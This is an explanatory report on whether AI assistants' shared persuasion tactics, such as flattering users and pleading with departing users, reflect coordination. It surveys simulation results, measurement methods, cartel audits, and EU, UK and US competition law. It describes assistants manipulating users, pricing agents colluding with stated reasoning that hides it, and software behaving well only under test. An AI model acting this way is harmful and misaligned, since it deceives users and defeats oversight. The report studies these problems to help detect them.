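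Affonso measured consumers' benefit as the quality of the chosen product minus its price, and ran each version of the market 100 times.

| Who learns | Average consumer benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (honest ranking and descriptions) | 0.303 | – |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | 9.6% better |
| Platform only | 0.222 | 27.0% worse |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | 37.1% worse |

If the two effects were independent, they would add up to a loss of 17.4%, but the actual loss was more than twice as large. Affonso's explanation is that the platform's ranking affects which products benefit from manipulation. When the platform ranks products by quality, the better sellers have higher profits to spend on tailoring their descriptions, so manipulation tends to help good products. When it ranks entirely by bids, poor products can buy the positions that the agent favours. In runs with a fixed ranking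 rule, sellers' manipulation helped consumers even when bids had a weight of two-thirds, and became very harmful only when quality did not count.

The comparison with 17.4% is less reliable than it looks. In the platform-only market, sellers never bid, and by Affonso's formula the platform earns money only from the winning seller's bid. The platform would therefore have earned nothing whatever it did, so it would have had no reason to learn a harmful ranking. The 27% loss may come from arbitrary choices instead of learned exploitation. The 37.1% loss in the full market does not depend on this comparison. When Affonso removed the agent's biases, the extra harm when both sides learn fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7, which suggests that the biases caused it.

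Despite the name, this is a case of shared incentives, and the sellers' profits even fell. Separate AI companies could similarly find the same weakness in people. If one company's tactic made users more vulnerable to another's, the tactics together could do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

The simulation cannot show whether competition would limit that harm, because its consumers keep using the platform no matter how badly the agent chooses, and they have no rival platform with honest rankings to switch to.

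## How to tell coordination from coincidence

To explain why several assistants flatter their users, an investigator would first have to measure how similar the assistants are, then work out how similar they would be without coordination. Nobody has done the whole investigation for persuasion tactics, but researchers have developed and tested most of the methods it would require.

### Measuring a shared tactic

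The investigator needs to send every assistant the same test conversations, word for word. If testers chatted freely, a difference between two assistants might come from the testers. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, ran tests like this on dozens of models. The conversational tests cost a median of three cents per model, so a researcher could afford to repeat them after every release.

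A single word in a test message can change how often an assistant agrees with the user. Parikh gave 45 models 20 decisions with two defensible options, such as whether to name a cat Luna or Willow. Older GPT and Claude models endorsed the user's choice slightly more often when the sentence ended in "right?" than when it was a neutral question, while the newest ones endorsed it about 30 percentage points less often. When the sentence ended in "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with the neutral question, by about 20 points on average. A test that used only one of these endings would therefore make the newest models look stubborn or compliant, depending on the ending. Investigators should write each test conversation in several wordings and send each wording several times, because an assistant's answers to the same wording vary.

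The next step is to write a coding scheme, a list of tactics with rules for recognizing each one. In Parikh's method, a person writes the codes after reading a sample of transcripts, and language models from several companies apply them to every transcript. A person then codes some of the transcripts without seeing the models' labels. Cohen's kappa measures how well the two sets of labels match. It is 0 when coders agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. In a study of how models respond to pressure from users, most of the codes behind the main findings had a kappa of 0.80 to 0.87. A code for whether the model cited its own nature or rules reached only 0.54, so findings that rely on it are less secure.

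Whether assistants look alike can depend on how detailed the coding scheme is. In the pressure study, users asked for things like a backdated doctor's note or praise for quitting a job to day-trade. The oldest third of the models gave in 43% of the time, compared with 23% for models released since mid-2025. The scheme also had 17 codes for how a model gave in or held firm, and six of them differed by company. Anthropic's models named the user's feelings and offered alternatives more than most, while OpenAI's gave fewer warnings. An investigator who recorded only whether models gave in would have missed these differences.

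The investigator also needs a human baseline, which means asking people to reply to the same conversations. If most people would praise a beginner's poem, two assistants that praise it may have learned only ordinary manners. Jo and colleagues point out that the researcher has to choose a particular population for the baseline. An assistant could easily flatter more than an editor does but less than a friend does. Professional advisers seem the fairer comparison for an assistant that gives business advice, and friends for a companion app.

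### How much agreement to expect

A null model specifies how often two assistants would agree if only the factors included in the model connected them. Suppose assistants A and B each have 200 test conversations. In half, a user shares a first poem, and in the other half, a user asks what is wrong with a business plan. These invented results show how often each assistant flattered the user.

| Conversations | Both flatter | Only A | Only B | Neither | Observed agreement | Expected agreement |
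|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 first poems | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 82% | 82% |
| 100 business plans | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 82% | 82% |
| All 200 together | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 | 82% | 50% |

The kind of conversation explains the 82% agreement in the bottom row. A and B each flatter 90% of the poets and 10% of the planners. Two unrelated assistants with those rates would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time within each group, exactly as often as A and B do. Once we know the kind of conversation, knowing A's reply doesn't help us predict B's. The agreement looks suspicious only if we ignore the groups, because each assistant flatters in half of all conversations and we would then expect two unrelated assistants to agree only 50% of the time.

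Excess agreement can be written as a share of the most there could be:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

This is the formula for Cohen's kappa. It gives 0.64 for all 200 conversations together and 0 for each group separately. For exam questions, *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses a related measure in which the expected agreement depends on how accurate the two models are.

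The assistants can share a tactic even when κ is 0. Both flatter 90% of poets, and the null model attributes that shared rate to the task. If human editors flattered only 40% of the same poets, both assistants would be 50 points above the human baseline. The investigator should therefore report how often each assistant uses the tactic compared with people, as well as how often both use it in the same conversations. With 200 independent conversations, an excess of three or four points over the expected agreement could easily be luck, because the standard error of an 82% agreement rate is about 2.7 points.

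Jo and colleagues advise researchers to use theory, not best fit, to decide what the null model may explain, and to check whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable null models. The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind study shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Jo and colleagues also say that finding a suitable null model for free text is still an open problem. Coding each reply for tactics as a set of yes-or-no answers avoids part of this problem but discards much of what the assistant wrote.

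### Testing for shared origins

If assistants share a tactic because of their origins, pairs with more overlap in training data or lineage should use more similar tactics. An investigator could test this by comparing companion apps built on the same model with apps built on different ones, controlling for each app's purpose.

Researchers can often trace a model's lineage when they have its weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) tested all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a common ancestor. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) compared Meta's Llama 2 with three models derived from it and seven that other developers had trained separately with the same architecture. The derived models scored between 0.336 and 0.996 for similarity, while the other seven all scored below 0.00005.

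These methods detect whether models share an ancestor. The independence tests check whether two models started from separate sets of random numbers, so models that two companies trained from scratch on identical text would pass as independent. The methods also need the models' weights, which the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini do not publish. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) presents tests that can work from a model's output, but running them requires the training data of the suspected parent model. Developers may be reluctant to disclose that data because of copyright claims or competition.

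If similarity rises with overlap, shared origins probably contribute, but companies that use the same supplier may also have similar customers and goals. If it doesn't rise, the sample may lack models with little overlap. Jo and colleagues could not rule out this explanation for the exam answers on the Helm leaderboard. On the other leaderboard, which had more varied contributors, models formed two clusters that seemed to match their developers and model families.

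An experiment could test more clearly whether clingy goodbyes come from fiction. A researcher could pretrain two small models on the same text, except that one model's text would omit scenes in which a character begs another to stay. If only the model trained on those scenes pleaded with departing users, the scenes would be enough to cause the pleading. That wouldn't prove that they caused it in Replika or PolyBuzz.

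### Testing for shared incentives

To test shared incentives, a researcher would take base models from different developers and train each on several rewards. Suppose flattery ends up at these rates:

| Reward | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | 85% | 78% |
| Accuracy | 12% | 5% |
| Random ratings | 40% | 15% |

Changing the reward from accuracy to approval raises flattery by 73 points in both models, while the two models differ by only 7 points under either reward. Training on random ratings serves as a control, because any further training might make the models more alike. After that training, the models differ by 25 points, so the accuracy and approval rewards brought them together. Each combination of model and reward would need several training runs, because a single run could give an unusual result by chance.

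None of the experiments described so far used this full design. El and Zou trained models from two companies to win over an audience, but did not train them toward a different goal for comparison. Wei and colleagues changed the reward, but used only Qwen models. A study could combine the two designs without access to any company's secrets.

A result like the one in the table would show that a reward can produce the same tactic in models with different starting points, but not that real companies use such a reward or that their users respond as the experiment's users did. If the models developed different tactics, shared incentives could still matter for simpler habits or after longer training.

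### Testing for mutual adjustment

An investigator can look for mutual adjustment by changing one assistant and seeing whether its rivals respond. In pricing research, the simplest version is a regression, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* took from Fish and colleagues:

pᵢ(t) = α + γ · pᵢ(t − 1) + δ · pⱼ(t − 1) + error

Here pᵢ is a seller's price, pⱼ is its rival's price and t is the round. If δ (which is not the discount factor here) is positive, a seller tends to follow its rival's price increases and cuts. For assistants, the share of bad plans that each one praises could replace the price.

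A positive δ does not prove collusion, because sellers can follow each other's prices down as well as up. In the study's repeat of the GPT-4 pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, two sellers in the same market usually ended up with similar prices, but many of those prices were closer to the competitive level than to the monopoly level.

A forced deviation is more informative because the researcher controls what changes. Researchers could let several assistants compete for the same users in a simulated market, save every assistant's state, and run the market forward twice from that point, once with one assistant made more candid and once without the change. The difference in the rivals' behaviour, averaged over many pairs of runs, would be their response. Researchers could also repeat the test with the rivals prevented from adapting. If the candid assistant profited only when its rivals couldn't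 respond, the threat of their response could be what had kept it manipulative. If candour lost users whether or not they could respond, that threat wouldn't be needed to explain the manipulation.

With real products, investigators would have to rely on changes that companies make at different times in different places, as the German petrol study relied on stations adopting software at different times. Suppose the market leader makes its assistant franker in France but not yet in Spain. A rival's rate of flattery then falls from 40% to 30% in France and from 40% to 36% in Spain. The four-point fall in Spain estimates how much the rate in France would have fallen anyway, so the other six points are the estimated response to the leader's change. The method would fail if the rival served the same version everywhere, because its response would then appear in both countries and cancel out.

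A rival that becomes franker after losing users may be punishing the company that dropped the shared tactic, or it may be competing for customers. In the earlier game, these are the same action. An investigator would have to find out whether each company could have gained by dropping the tactic alone, and whether the assistants gradually returned to flattery afterward. A lack of response would be evidence against mutual adjustment only if the rivals had noticed the change and had time to act.

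### Why real markets give unclear answers

There are too few companies for much statistical certainty. Five companies make ten pairs, but each company appears in four of them, so the pairs are not independent observations. Updates are also scarce. At five major updates a year, collecting ten observations of one assistant takes two years. With only ten, a correlation between two companies' changes would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

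If assistants personalize their responses, tests on new accounts will miss tactics that depend on a user's history. Investigators could build histories on test accounts or ask users to donate conversations, though volunteers may differ from other users.

Unconnected companies can change at the same time because they are reacting to the same event. In Parikh's tests, successive GPT, Claude and Qwen models all became more resistant to "right?". This trend is consistent with their makers responding separately to public criticism of sycophancy, copying one another, or adopting similar training methods.

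Tests also become less reliable with age. Public test conversations can end up in training data, and companies may update a model without notice. Parikh recommends adding new scenes alongside the fixed ones. New scenes can reveal that an assistant has learned the answers to the fixed ones, which are still needed for comparisons over time.

The most useful records are private. Reward weights, training data and internal test results could show why a company kept a tactic, and managers' messages could show whether they were watching a rival. A model's explanation of its own conduct is no substitute for these records. *Faithful yet Collusive* (Lee and Park, 2026) found that a pricing model's stated reasoning does not reliably reveal collusion.

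### What cartel screens and algorithm audits look for

Competition authorities have long had to find secret agreements among people. A cartel screen is a statistical check for conduct that would make little sense for firms acting independently. Suppose one builder wins most public contracts by bidding far below the others. It could have bid more and still won, so the wide gaps are odd unless it knew the others would bid high. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) describes a more general test by Chassang and colleagues, which checks whether a history of bids is consistent with any beliefs competitive firms could have held.

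Hartline and colleagues propose a similar check for pricing algorithms, using data that each seller records while its program runs. Examining the program's code instead could expose trade secrets and would reveal little if the program is a neural network. Testing it on simulated markets could miss the conditions in which it colludes, and a program could behave well only during tests, as Volkswagen's cars did on emissions. The audit doesn't treat matching prices alone as evidence of collusion. Hotels in a business district, for example, all charge more on weekdays because they know when business travellers come.

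The audit instead measures calibrated regret, the average profit a seller gave up by not replacing the prices it used with better ones:

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the seller's price in round t, uₜ(p) is the profit that price p would have earned in that round, and T is the number of rounds. The rule σ replaces every use of a given price with another, for example 1.66 whenever the seller charged 1.93. In the two-seller market described earlier, a seller sharing the monopoly price has a regret of about 0.074 per round, because it could have earned that much more by undercutting. At the competitive price, regret is zero.

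This audit could also catch the arrangement in which one seller draws random prices and keeps prices high without threats. That seller earns about 0.37 per round, although it could earn almost 1 by always slightly undercutting its rival.

Regret depends on what other prices would have earned, which nobody observes directly. The original audit therefore required sellers to give every possible price some chance of being used. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, dropped this requirement. For prices a seller never tried, they assume the outcome least favourable to the seller, and the seller passes only if its regret is still low.

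The auditor also needs to know the seller's costs roughly. In the two-seller market, the monopoly price of 1.925 would be a competitive response if the seller's cost were about 1.53 instead of 1, so an auditor who accepted such a high cost would pass a seller that was colluding fully. Hartline, Wang and Zhang found the same problem in simulations. Their Q-learning sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, but passed when the auditor allowed too wide a range of costs.

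For assistants, the nearest equivalent to these records is a company's A/B test results. If the tests repeatedly showed that a more candid version would earn more, and the company kept releasing the manipulative one, its regret would be a good reason to investigate. Regret would be less useful as proof of wrongdoing, because the same calculation would also flag companies that refused to manipulate users even when manipulation would earn more, and a short test could miss users who take months to value candour.

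### What the UK authority can investigate

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) says it is already screening markets for algorithmic collusion. The CMA's *AI and collusion* (March 2026) follows the legal scholars Ezrachi and Stucke in describing four ways algorithms could be involved in collusion. Firms may use software to carry out an ordinary cartel agreement, share sensitive information through a common algorithm or data hub, use programs that respond to rivals in predictable ways, or deploy AI that learns to coordinate without anyone intending it.

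The third and fourth possibilities could involve mutual adjustment. None of the four fits assistants that flatter users only because each company found flattery profitable. The CMA's account focuses on prices and does not explain how its screens work, so the screens may be unable to detect shared persuasion tactics.

The CMA has other ways to obtain evidence. It offers rewards of up to £250,000 for information about illegal cartels, and its leniency policy now covers firms that report exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm. It can also open a market investigation, which may let it remedy problems caused by coordination without establishing whether firms reached an understanding. This matters for assistants because behavioural tests alone may never show whether they did. The CMA also uses AI agents to look for breaches of consumer law, and these could find a manipulative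 product whether or not its rivals behave the same way.

### Access to data under EU law

The EU's Digital Services Act gives outside researchers a route to some private company data. This route covers online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, which requires at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. In *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the Commission announced on 31 August 2026 that ChatGPT would join this group as a search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties.

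Researchers who want private data must belong to a research organization, be independent of commercial interests and publish their results free of charge, according to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025). The research must concern a systemic risk in the EU or a company's efforts to reduce one. The listed risks include harm to mental well-being, elections and consumer protection, but not collusion. Researchers studying shared tactics would therefore probably have to justify their request by citing harm to users.

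The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) gives examples of data that researchers can request, including people's engagement histories, the data used to personalize recommendations, and the results of A/B tests on new features. These could help with the problem of personalized conversations and show which tactics a company knew would bring people back. The examples don't include training data or reward weights, though the list isn't exhaustive. A national regulator normally has 80 working days to decide whether to send the company a request. The company can ask for changes, but commercial concerns don't automatically entitle it to refuse.

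It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these rights cover. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) reports that a request for the names of election candidates should fall under the law, while a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Much of the persuasion that matters here happens in conversations like the second. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators accepted that argument, researchers would have a stronger claim to data about ordinary conversations.

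Agence Europe reports that the Commission thinks the law could also cover other assistants if their large AI models are built into a designated service, and gives Grok, which is part of the social network X, as an example. The research group AlgorithmWatch is already using its access rights to study how Google's AI search summaries affect news sites. But a companion app with fewer than 45 million monthly users in the EU would fall outside these rules, however strongly it influenced those users. Researchers could learn why OpenAI kept a tactic from ChatGPT data alone, but to test whether OpenAI and its rivals adjusted to each other, they would also need dated records from the rivals.

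The law also requires annual independent audits, but the companies choose their own auditors (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026, *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*). An auditor examining one company's compliance has no particular reason to compare its assistant with a competitor's.

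## When antitrust law treats parallel conduct as an agreement

Suppose two AI companies kept flattering their users only because each feared how the other would respond if it became candid. Economists would call this tacit collusion. It would probably be lawful in the United States, because the main law against collusion requires an agreement, and fear of a rival's reaction isn't one. But judges can infer an agreement from how firms behave, and two recent appeals over the same hotel-pricing software show what they look for.

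### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits every "contract, combination" or "conspiracy" in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains trade a little, since a bakery that promises its bread to one café can't sell the same loaves to another, so courts apply the law only to unreasonable restraints. They treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, as illegal per se, meaning illegal without proof that they did any harm. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition in a particular market against the benefits.

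The plaintiff must always show an agreement. Courts have described this as a "meeting of minds" or a "conscious commitment to a common scheme", according to *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a decision by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey and nearby states. An agreement can be tacit, but it still involves a commitment between the firms. This differs from tacit collusion, in which each firm may only be predicting what the other will do.

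The managers of the two petrol stations can read each other's signs. If both keep prices high because each expects the other to match any cut, they are engaging in conscious parallelism, which is lawful. Judge Bea (2025), in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC*, attributes such conduct to watching competitors and to "the pressures of an interdependent market". If one manager rang the other and they promised to hold their prices, that agreement would be illegal per se, even if the prices were the same.

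Because conspirators rarely leave a written contract, plaintiffs can rely on circumstantial evidence. They have to show parallel conduct and also plus factors, meaning further evidence that suggests an agreement. The Third Circuit lists three kinds, though it says there may be others:

- The firms had a motive to conspire.
- A firm acted against its own interests, doing something that would be irrational in a competitive market.
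- Other evidence points to a traditional conspiracy, such as the exchange of assurances.

The first two kinds often prove little in a market with only a few large sellers. Every seller there would like higher prices, and each may sensibly decline to undercut the others because they would notice and respond. Motive and apparent self-sacrifice then show no more than conscious parallelism, so a court will usually want something of the third kind.

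Outsiders seldom have that evidence when they sue. They can demand a company's emails and internal records only in discovery, which they reach only if the judge does not dismiss the complaint. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts that make an agreement plausible. The facts need not make it probable, but they must create a reasonable expectation that discovery will reveal evidence of it. Customers in that case had alleged that regional phone companies agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The court ruled that the complaint should be dismissed because each company could have had its own reasons for staying out.

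This standard would be a serious obstacle for anyone suing over shared persuasion tactics. The records that could distinguish coordination from coincidence are mostly private, and a plaintiff probably could not obtain them just by showing that several assistants flatter their users at similar rates.

### Should tacit collusion be illegal?

Lawyers have argued for more than sixty years about whether the agreement requirement makes sense. In a 1962 article in the *Harvard Law Review*, Donald Turner argued that a firm that considers its rivals' likely reactions is behaving as any sensible firm would. He also thought there was no workable remedy. A court can order the two petrol managers to stop phoning each other, but it can't sensibly order each to set prices as if the other would never respond. To enforce such an order, the court would have to decide what the price should be, like a price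 regulator. Turner preferred to break up the dominant firms.

Richard Posner replied in the *Stanford Law Review* in 1969 that firms engage in tacit collusion by choice. One seller raises its price hoping that others will follow, and they choose to follow instead of taking its customers. Posner compared this to an offer that the others accept by their conduct, and saw no reason Section 1 could not cover it. Punishing firms for this would give them a reason to stop, without requiring a court to dictate prices.

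Posner later became a federal appeals judge and took a more cautious position. In a 2015 ruling in favour of phone companies that had raised their text-message prices, he wrote that tacit collusion was not illegal under Section 1. One difficulty with making it illegal is that a company could face liability for raising its price if its competitors independently did the same.

In *Competition Policy and Price Fixing* (2013), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow criticized the law's focus on communication because buyers pay just as much when sellers reach a high price without talking. Sellers that can do this may also be the most dangerous, because they probably operate in markets where collusion is easy and lasts. A rule that catches only sellers who need to talk could therefore miss the worst cases. Kaplow would have authorities look for economic evidence of coordinated high prices and use fines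 to deter them, which answers Turner's objection about court orders.

Kaplow's approach depends on distinguishing a coordinated price from a competitive one. This is difficult even for prices, and persuasion tactics have no established competitive benchmark.

In 2018, the economist Joseph Harrington proposed making pricing algorithms illegal per se if they have properties that support collusion, such as punishing a rival for cutting its price. The authorities would not need to prove that the sellers had agreed on anything. Human sellers can hide a plan to punish price cuts in their heads, so courts look for the communication that created the plan. With a pricing program, investigators can examine the strategy directly or test it by feeding the program different prices.

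That proposal would cover the Q-learning programs that answered a forced price cut with a price war, if the pattern deters undercutting. It would be harder to apply to assistants. Their makers, not the models, usually decide how to respond to competitors, so a test of the software could miss the relevant strategy. A ban on retaliation also wouldn't cover a model that flatters users because they reward it for doing so, since the model isn't punishing anyone.

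### Concerted practices in Europe

EU law goes somewhat further than Section 1. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty covers both agreements and concerted practices, in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation without concluding a full agreement. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, developed this definition in a 1972 case about dye manufacturers. A concerted practice may exist if one competitor discloses its intended prices to another and the other takes them into account, even if they haven't worked out a plan.

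The definition still requires direct or indirect contact, so firms may observe their rivals and adapt intelligently to what they do. In its 1993 *Wood Pulp* judgment, the court held that parallel conduct does not prove a concerted practice unless concertation is the only plausible explanation. Producers had announced similar prices at similar times, but an open market with few large suppliers could explain that just as well. European law would therefore also have trouble reaching assistants that adjusted to one another with no contact between their makers.

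Staying silent can be riskier when a shared supplier proposes the restriction. In *Eturas* (2016), the administrator of a Lithuanian booking system sent travel agencies a message saying it would limit online discounts to 3%, then built the limit into the software. The Court of Justice held that agencies which knew about the message could be presumed to have taken part unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting or telling the authorities. Sending the message did not by itself prove that every agency had read it.

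A similar case could arise if a model supplier told the developers of every companion app using its model that none of them would offer a mode that lets users leave without the app pleading with them to stay. A developer that read the message and carried on could struggle to claim that it had acted independently. If the supplier merely released a model more prone to such pleading, without announcing a common restriction, the comparison with *Eturas* would be much weaker.

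### Two cases about the same hotel software

The American law firm Covington notes that several trial courts have dismissed Section 1 claims based on pricing software. The first two appeals both concerned Cendyn, whose programs recommend room rates to casino hotels. Guests in Las Vegas lost in August 2025, but on 29 July 2026 guests in Atlantic City won the right to continue their case.

The guests in both cities began with a theory of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which competitors agree with one another through a common supplier or partner. Cendyn would be the hub of the wheel and each hotel's contract with it a spoke. To prove price fixing, the guests also needed a rim, an agreement that connected the hotels themselves. These were the main allegations before the two appeals courts:

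| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged restraint | Separate software licences that together raised prices | A price-fixing agreement among the hotels, through Cendyn |
| When hotels adopted the software | 2004 to about 2014 | 2004 to 2018 |
| Use of rivals' confidential data | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Share of recommendations accepted | 90% | 90% |
| Result | Dismissal upheld | Case revived |

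The Las Vegas guests had abandoned their hub-and-spoke claim during the appeal. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for much of the western United States, therefore had to decide only whether competing hotels could break the law by independently buying the same software if prices then rose. Judge Bea answered that they did not, because a licence to use the software did not stop any hotel from competing or reduce its reason to compete. Hotels could have followed the recommendations because they trusted them or found it convenient. Even if each hotel had known that its competitors used the software, its own decision to use it would have been lawful without an agreement among them.

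Bea wrote in a footnote that the analysis might change if Cendyn had shared hotels' confidential information with their competitors. In another, he wrote that the freedom to reject recommendations would not protect the hotels if they had agreed to follow them. The court did not decide whether a hotel restrains trade by giving a supplier binding control over its prices. The Supreme Court declined to review the case in April 2026, according to Law360's *Richard Gibson, et al., Petitioners v. Cendyn Group, LLC, et al* (2026).

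The Atlantic City guests alleged that each hotel continuously sent Cendyn its current, non-public prices and occupancy. The software allegedly analysed these figures together with the same kind of data from competing hotels and recommended a rate to each. The guests also alleged that the hotels knew their data influenced the rates recommended to their rivals, and vice versa.

The trial judge had found no allegation in the complaint that Cendyn pooled the data. The Third Circuit disagreed and said the guests could not be expected to explain how secret software works before discovery. It made no finding about what the software does. The case now depends on evidence that the guests have yet to produce.

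The guests in both cities alleged the same 90% acceptance rate, so pooled data had more influence on the different outcomes than that figure did. In the Atlantic City case, the court treated the rate as part of the hotels' parallel conduct and as support for an agreement to follow Cendyn's prices. The guests also alleged that hotels needed special permission to override a recommendation and that Cendyn scored hotels on how often they overrode one. The court acknowledged that the case might have failed if hotels had routinely departed from the recommendations. But a high acceptance rate alone could mean that the advice was good.

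The alleged data exchange helped explain why a hotel might feel safe charging more. The court said firms rarely have a legitimate reason to give competitors the benefit of sensitive commercial information in such circumstances. Exchanging information isn't always illegal, but it can help support an inference of price fixing.

Other allegations mattered too. Casino hotels have an unusually strong reason to fill their rooms, because guests gamble. Yet the Atlantic City hotels allegedly kept raising their rates as occupancy fell. According to the complaint, they rented 5% fewer rooms in 2022 than in 2019 and charged 25% more for them. A Cendyn executive also encouraged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the company allegedly led industry discussions about avoiding price wars.

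The hotels' pricing has possible explanations other than collusion, although the court said it could think of none. The court itself explained that firms in a concentrated market may avoid price cuts because their rivals would match them. General inflation could also account for part of the increase, since US consumer prices rose by about 14% between 2019 and 2022. These are reasons to doubt that the guests will win at trial, but at this stage they only had to show that an agreement was plausible.

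Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Casino Hotels*, say the decision may conflict with the Las Vegas ruling, and that the conflict could eventually interest the Supreme Court. The conflict is smaller than the opposite results suggest, because the Ninth Circuit never decided whether the Las Vegas hotels had agreed with one another. Holland & Knight (2026), another law firm, sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if plaintiffs allege that competitors pooled sensitive data through the software, but fail otherwise. A&O Shearman's *Third Circuit Permits Algorithmic Pricing Case Against Atlantic City Hotels* says courts are more likely to infer an agreement if each company knew its confidential data affected its competitors' recommended prices.

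US antitrust agencies have argued for a broader rule. According to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Implications of Algorithmic Pricing* (2025), a supplier's proposal for collective action could establish a violation if companies then accepted it by their conduct, such as by signing up for the software. This resembles Posner's idea of an offer and acceptance, but it starts with an actual invitation, so a company that bought the software without one would not have accepted anything.

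### RealPage and new state laws

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In 2024 the US Justice Department and several states sued the company, alleging that landlords gave it confidential information about their leases and that it used this information to help them avoid competing. RealPage and the department proposed a settlement in November 2025, in which the company did not admit wrongdoing.

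The settlement would bar the software from using competitors' non-public data when it sets rents. RealPage could still train its models on such data, but only if they were at least 12 months old. It would also have to change features that discouraged rent reductions or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. These terms treat a model's training data differently from the data it receives in use. That distinction could matter for assistants, since a developer may train one model on many customers' conversations without showing one customer's records to another.

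Related cases against RealPage continue. Five attorneys general may seek fines and court orders against the company and landlords, but private settlements prevent them from seeking damages for their residents, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. In the national group of private lawsuits, a federal judge has refused to let states join settlement talks but will consider their objections, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*. Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that a judge has cancelled the March 2027 jury trial date in the District of Columbia's case.

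Two states have changed their laws so that plaintiffs don't have to rely entirely on older definitions of conspiracy. New York's law, in force since December 2025, covers only residential rents. It prohibits landlords from knowingly or recklessly setting rents using software that gathers data from several landlords and recommends terms to them. The law treats this as collusion, so a tenant would not have to prove a separate agreement between the landlords.

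California's law, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to all industries, prohibits using a common pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy or coercing someone into adopting the algorithm's recommendations. It defines a common pricing algorithm as a method that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. Plaintiffs suing under the state's antitrust law must still plausibly allege a conspiracy, but they no longer have to allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. That could help them when similar conduct has both an innocent and a suspicious explanation.

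California's law might apply to assistants because its definition of "commercial term" includes the level of service. A plaintiff might argue that candid advice is part of an assistant's service, but would still have to show that the assistants used a common method that relied on competitor data, and that there was either a conspiracy or coercion. Nobody has tested this argument in court.

### Can companies compete on candour?

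Antitrust law covers agreements about quality as well as price. If three coffee shops agreed to keep their prices unchanged but use cheaper beans, their customers would be worse off, and switching among the three wouldn't help. An agreement to make assistants less candid could harm users in much the same way, even if every assistant were free.

In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), the Supreme Court upheld a ruling against dentists who had agreed to withhold patients' X-rays from insurers. The insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether treatment was necessary. The court ruled as it did because the dentists had jointly refused to provide something their customers wanted. Companies that agreed to withhold honest criticism from users who wanted it would be doing something comparable.

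In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler on systems that clean diesel emissions. The three companies had not agreed on car prices, but they had avoided competing to clean emissions better than the law required, even though they had the technology to do so. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel.

A persuasion tactic could therefore be a term of competition if it affects what users get from an assistant. Candour about a user's business plan and letting a user leave without making her feel guilty both seem to qualify. The law would be harder to apply to a tactic that affected what people believed but didn't change anything they looked for when choosing a product.

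US courts would probably examine an agreement on such a tactic under the rule of reason, because they have little experience with the effects of such agreements. The plaintiff would have to define a market and show that the agreement harmed competition there. In case A of the earlier game, where manipulation attracts users, both companies would manipulate them anyway, so an agreement to do it might have no effect. In case B, where candour attracts users, an agreement to keep manipulating them would deprive them of the better product that competition would have supplied.

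An agreement to manipulate users less could still restrict competition in case A. A court might view flattery as a feature customers value, even if it harms them. To justify limiting it, the companies might have to show that users would choose less flattery if they understood its effects, or that the limit made the market work better in some other way.

### From hotel software to assistants

If two companies train their assistants separately and both assistants learn to flatter users, there is no agreement under Section 1 of the Sherman Act. It makes no difference whether the cause is similar training text or similar users. If managers also study each other's products and decide to match them, that is still parallel conduct rather than an agreement.

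Courts would look for plus factors, but the first two might not help. Any company that sells advertising or subscriptions has a motive to hold users' attention. In case A, flattering users also serves each company's own interests, so it isn't evidence of a conspiracy. Case B looks more suspicious because each company gives up the extra profit it could make by becoming candid alone, but fear of its rival's response could explain that. In a market with few companies, that explanation would defeat the inference of a conspiracy unless there were other evidence, such as an exchange of assurances.

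Several AI companies might buy ratings from the same supplier, whose raters prefer answers that praise the user. Bea gives the similar example of a market-research firm that works for competing hotels. If the firm tells them all that guests like to sleep late, they may all start selling a later check-out. The hotels have the same information but still compete for guests. A common supplier of ordinary ratings would likewise create shared incentives or shared origins without creating an agreement.

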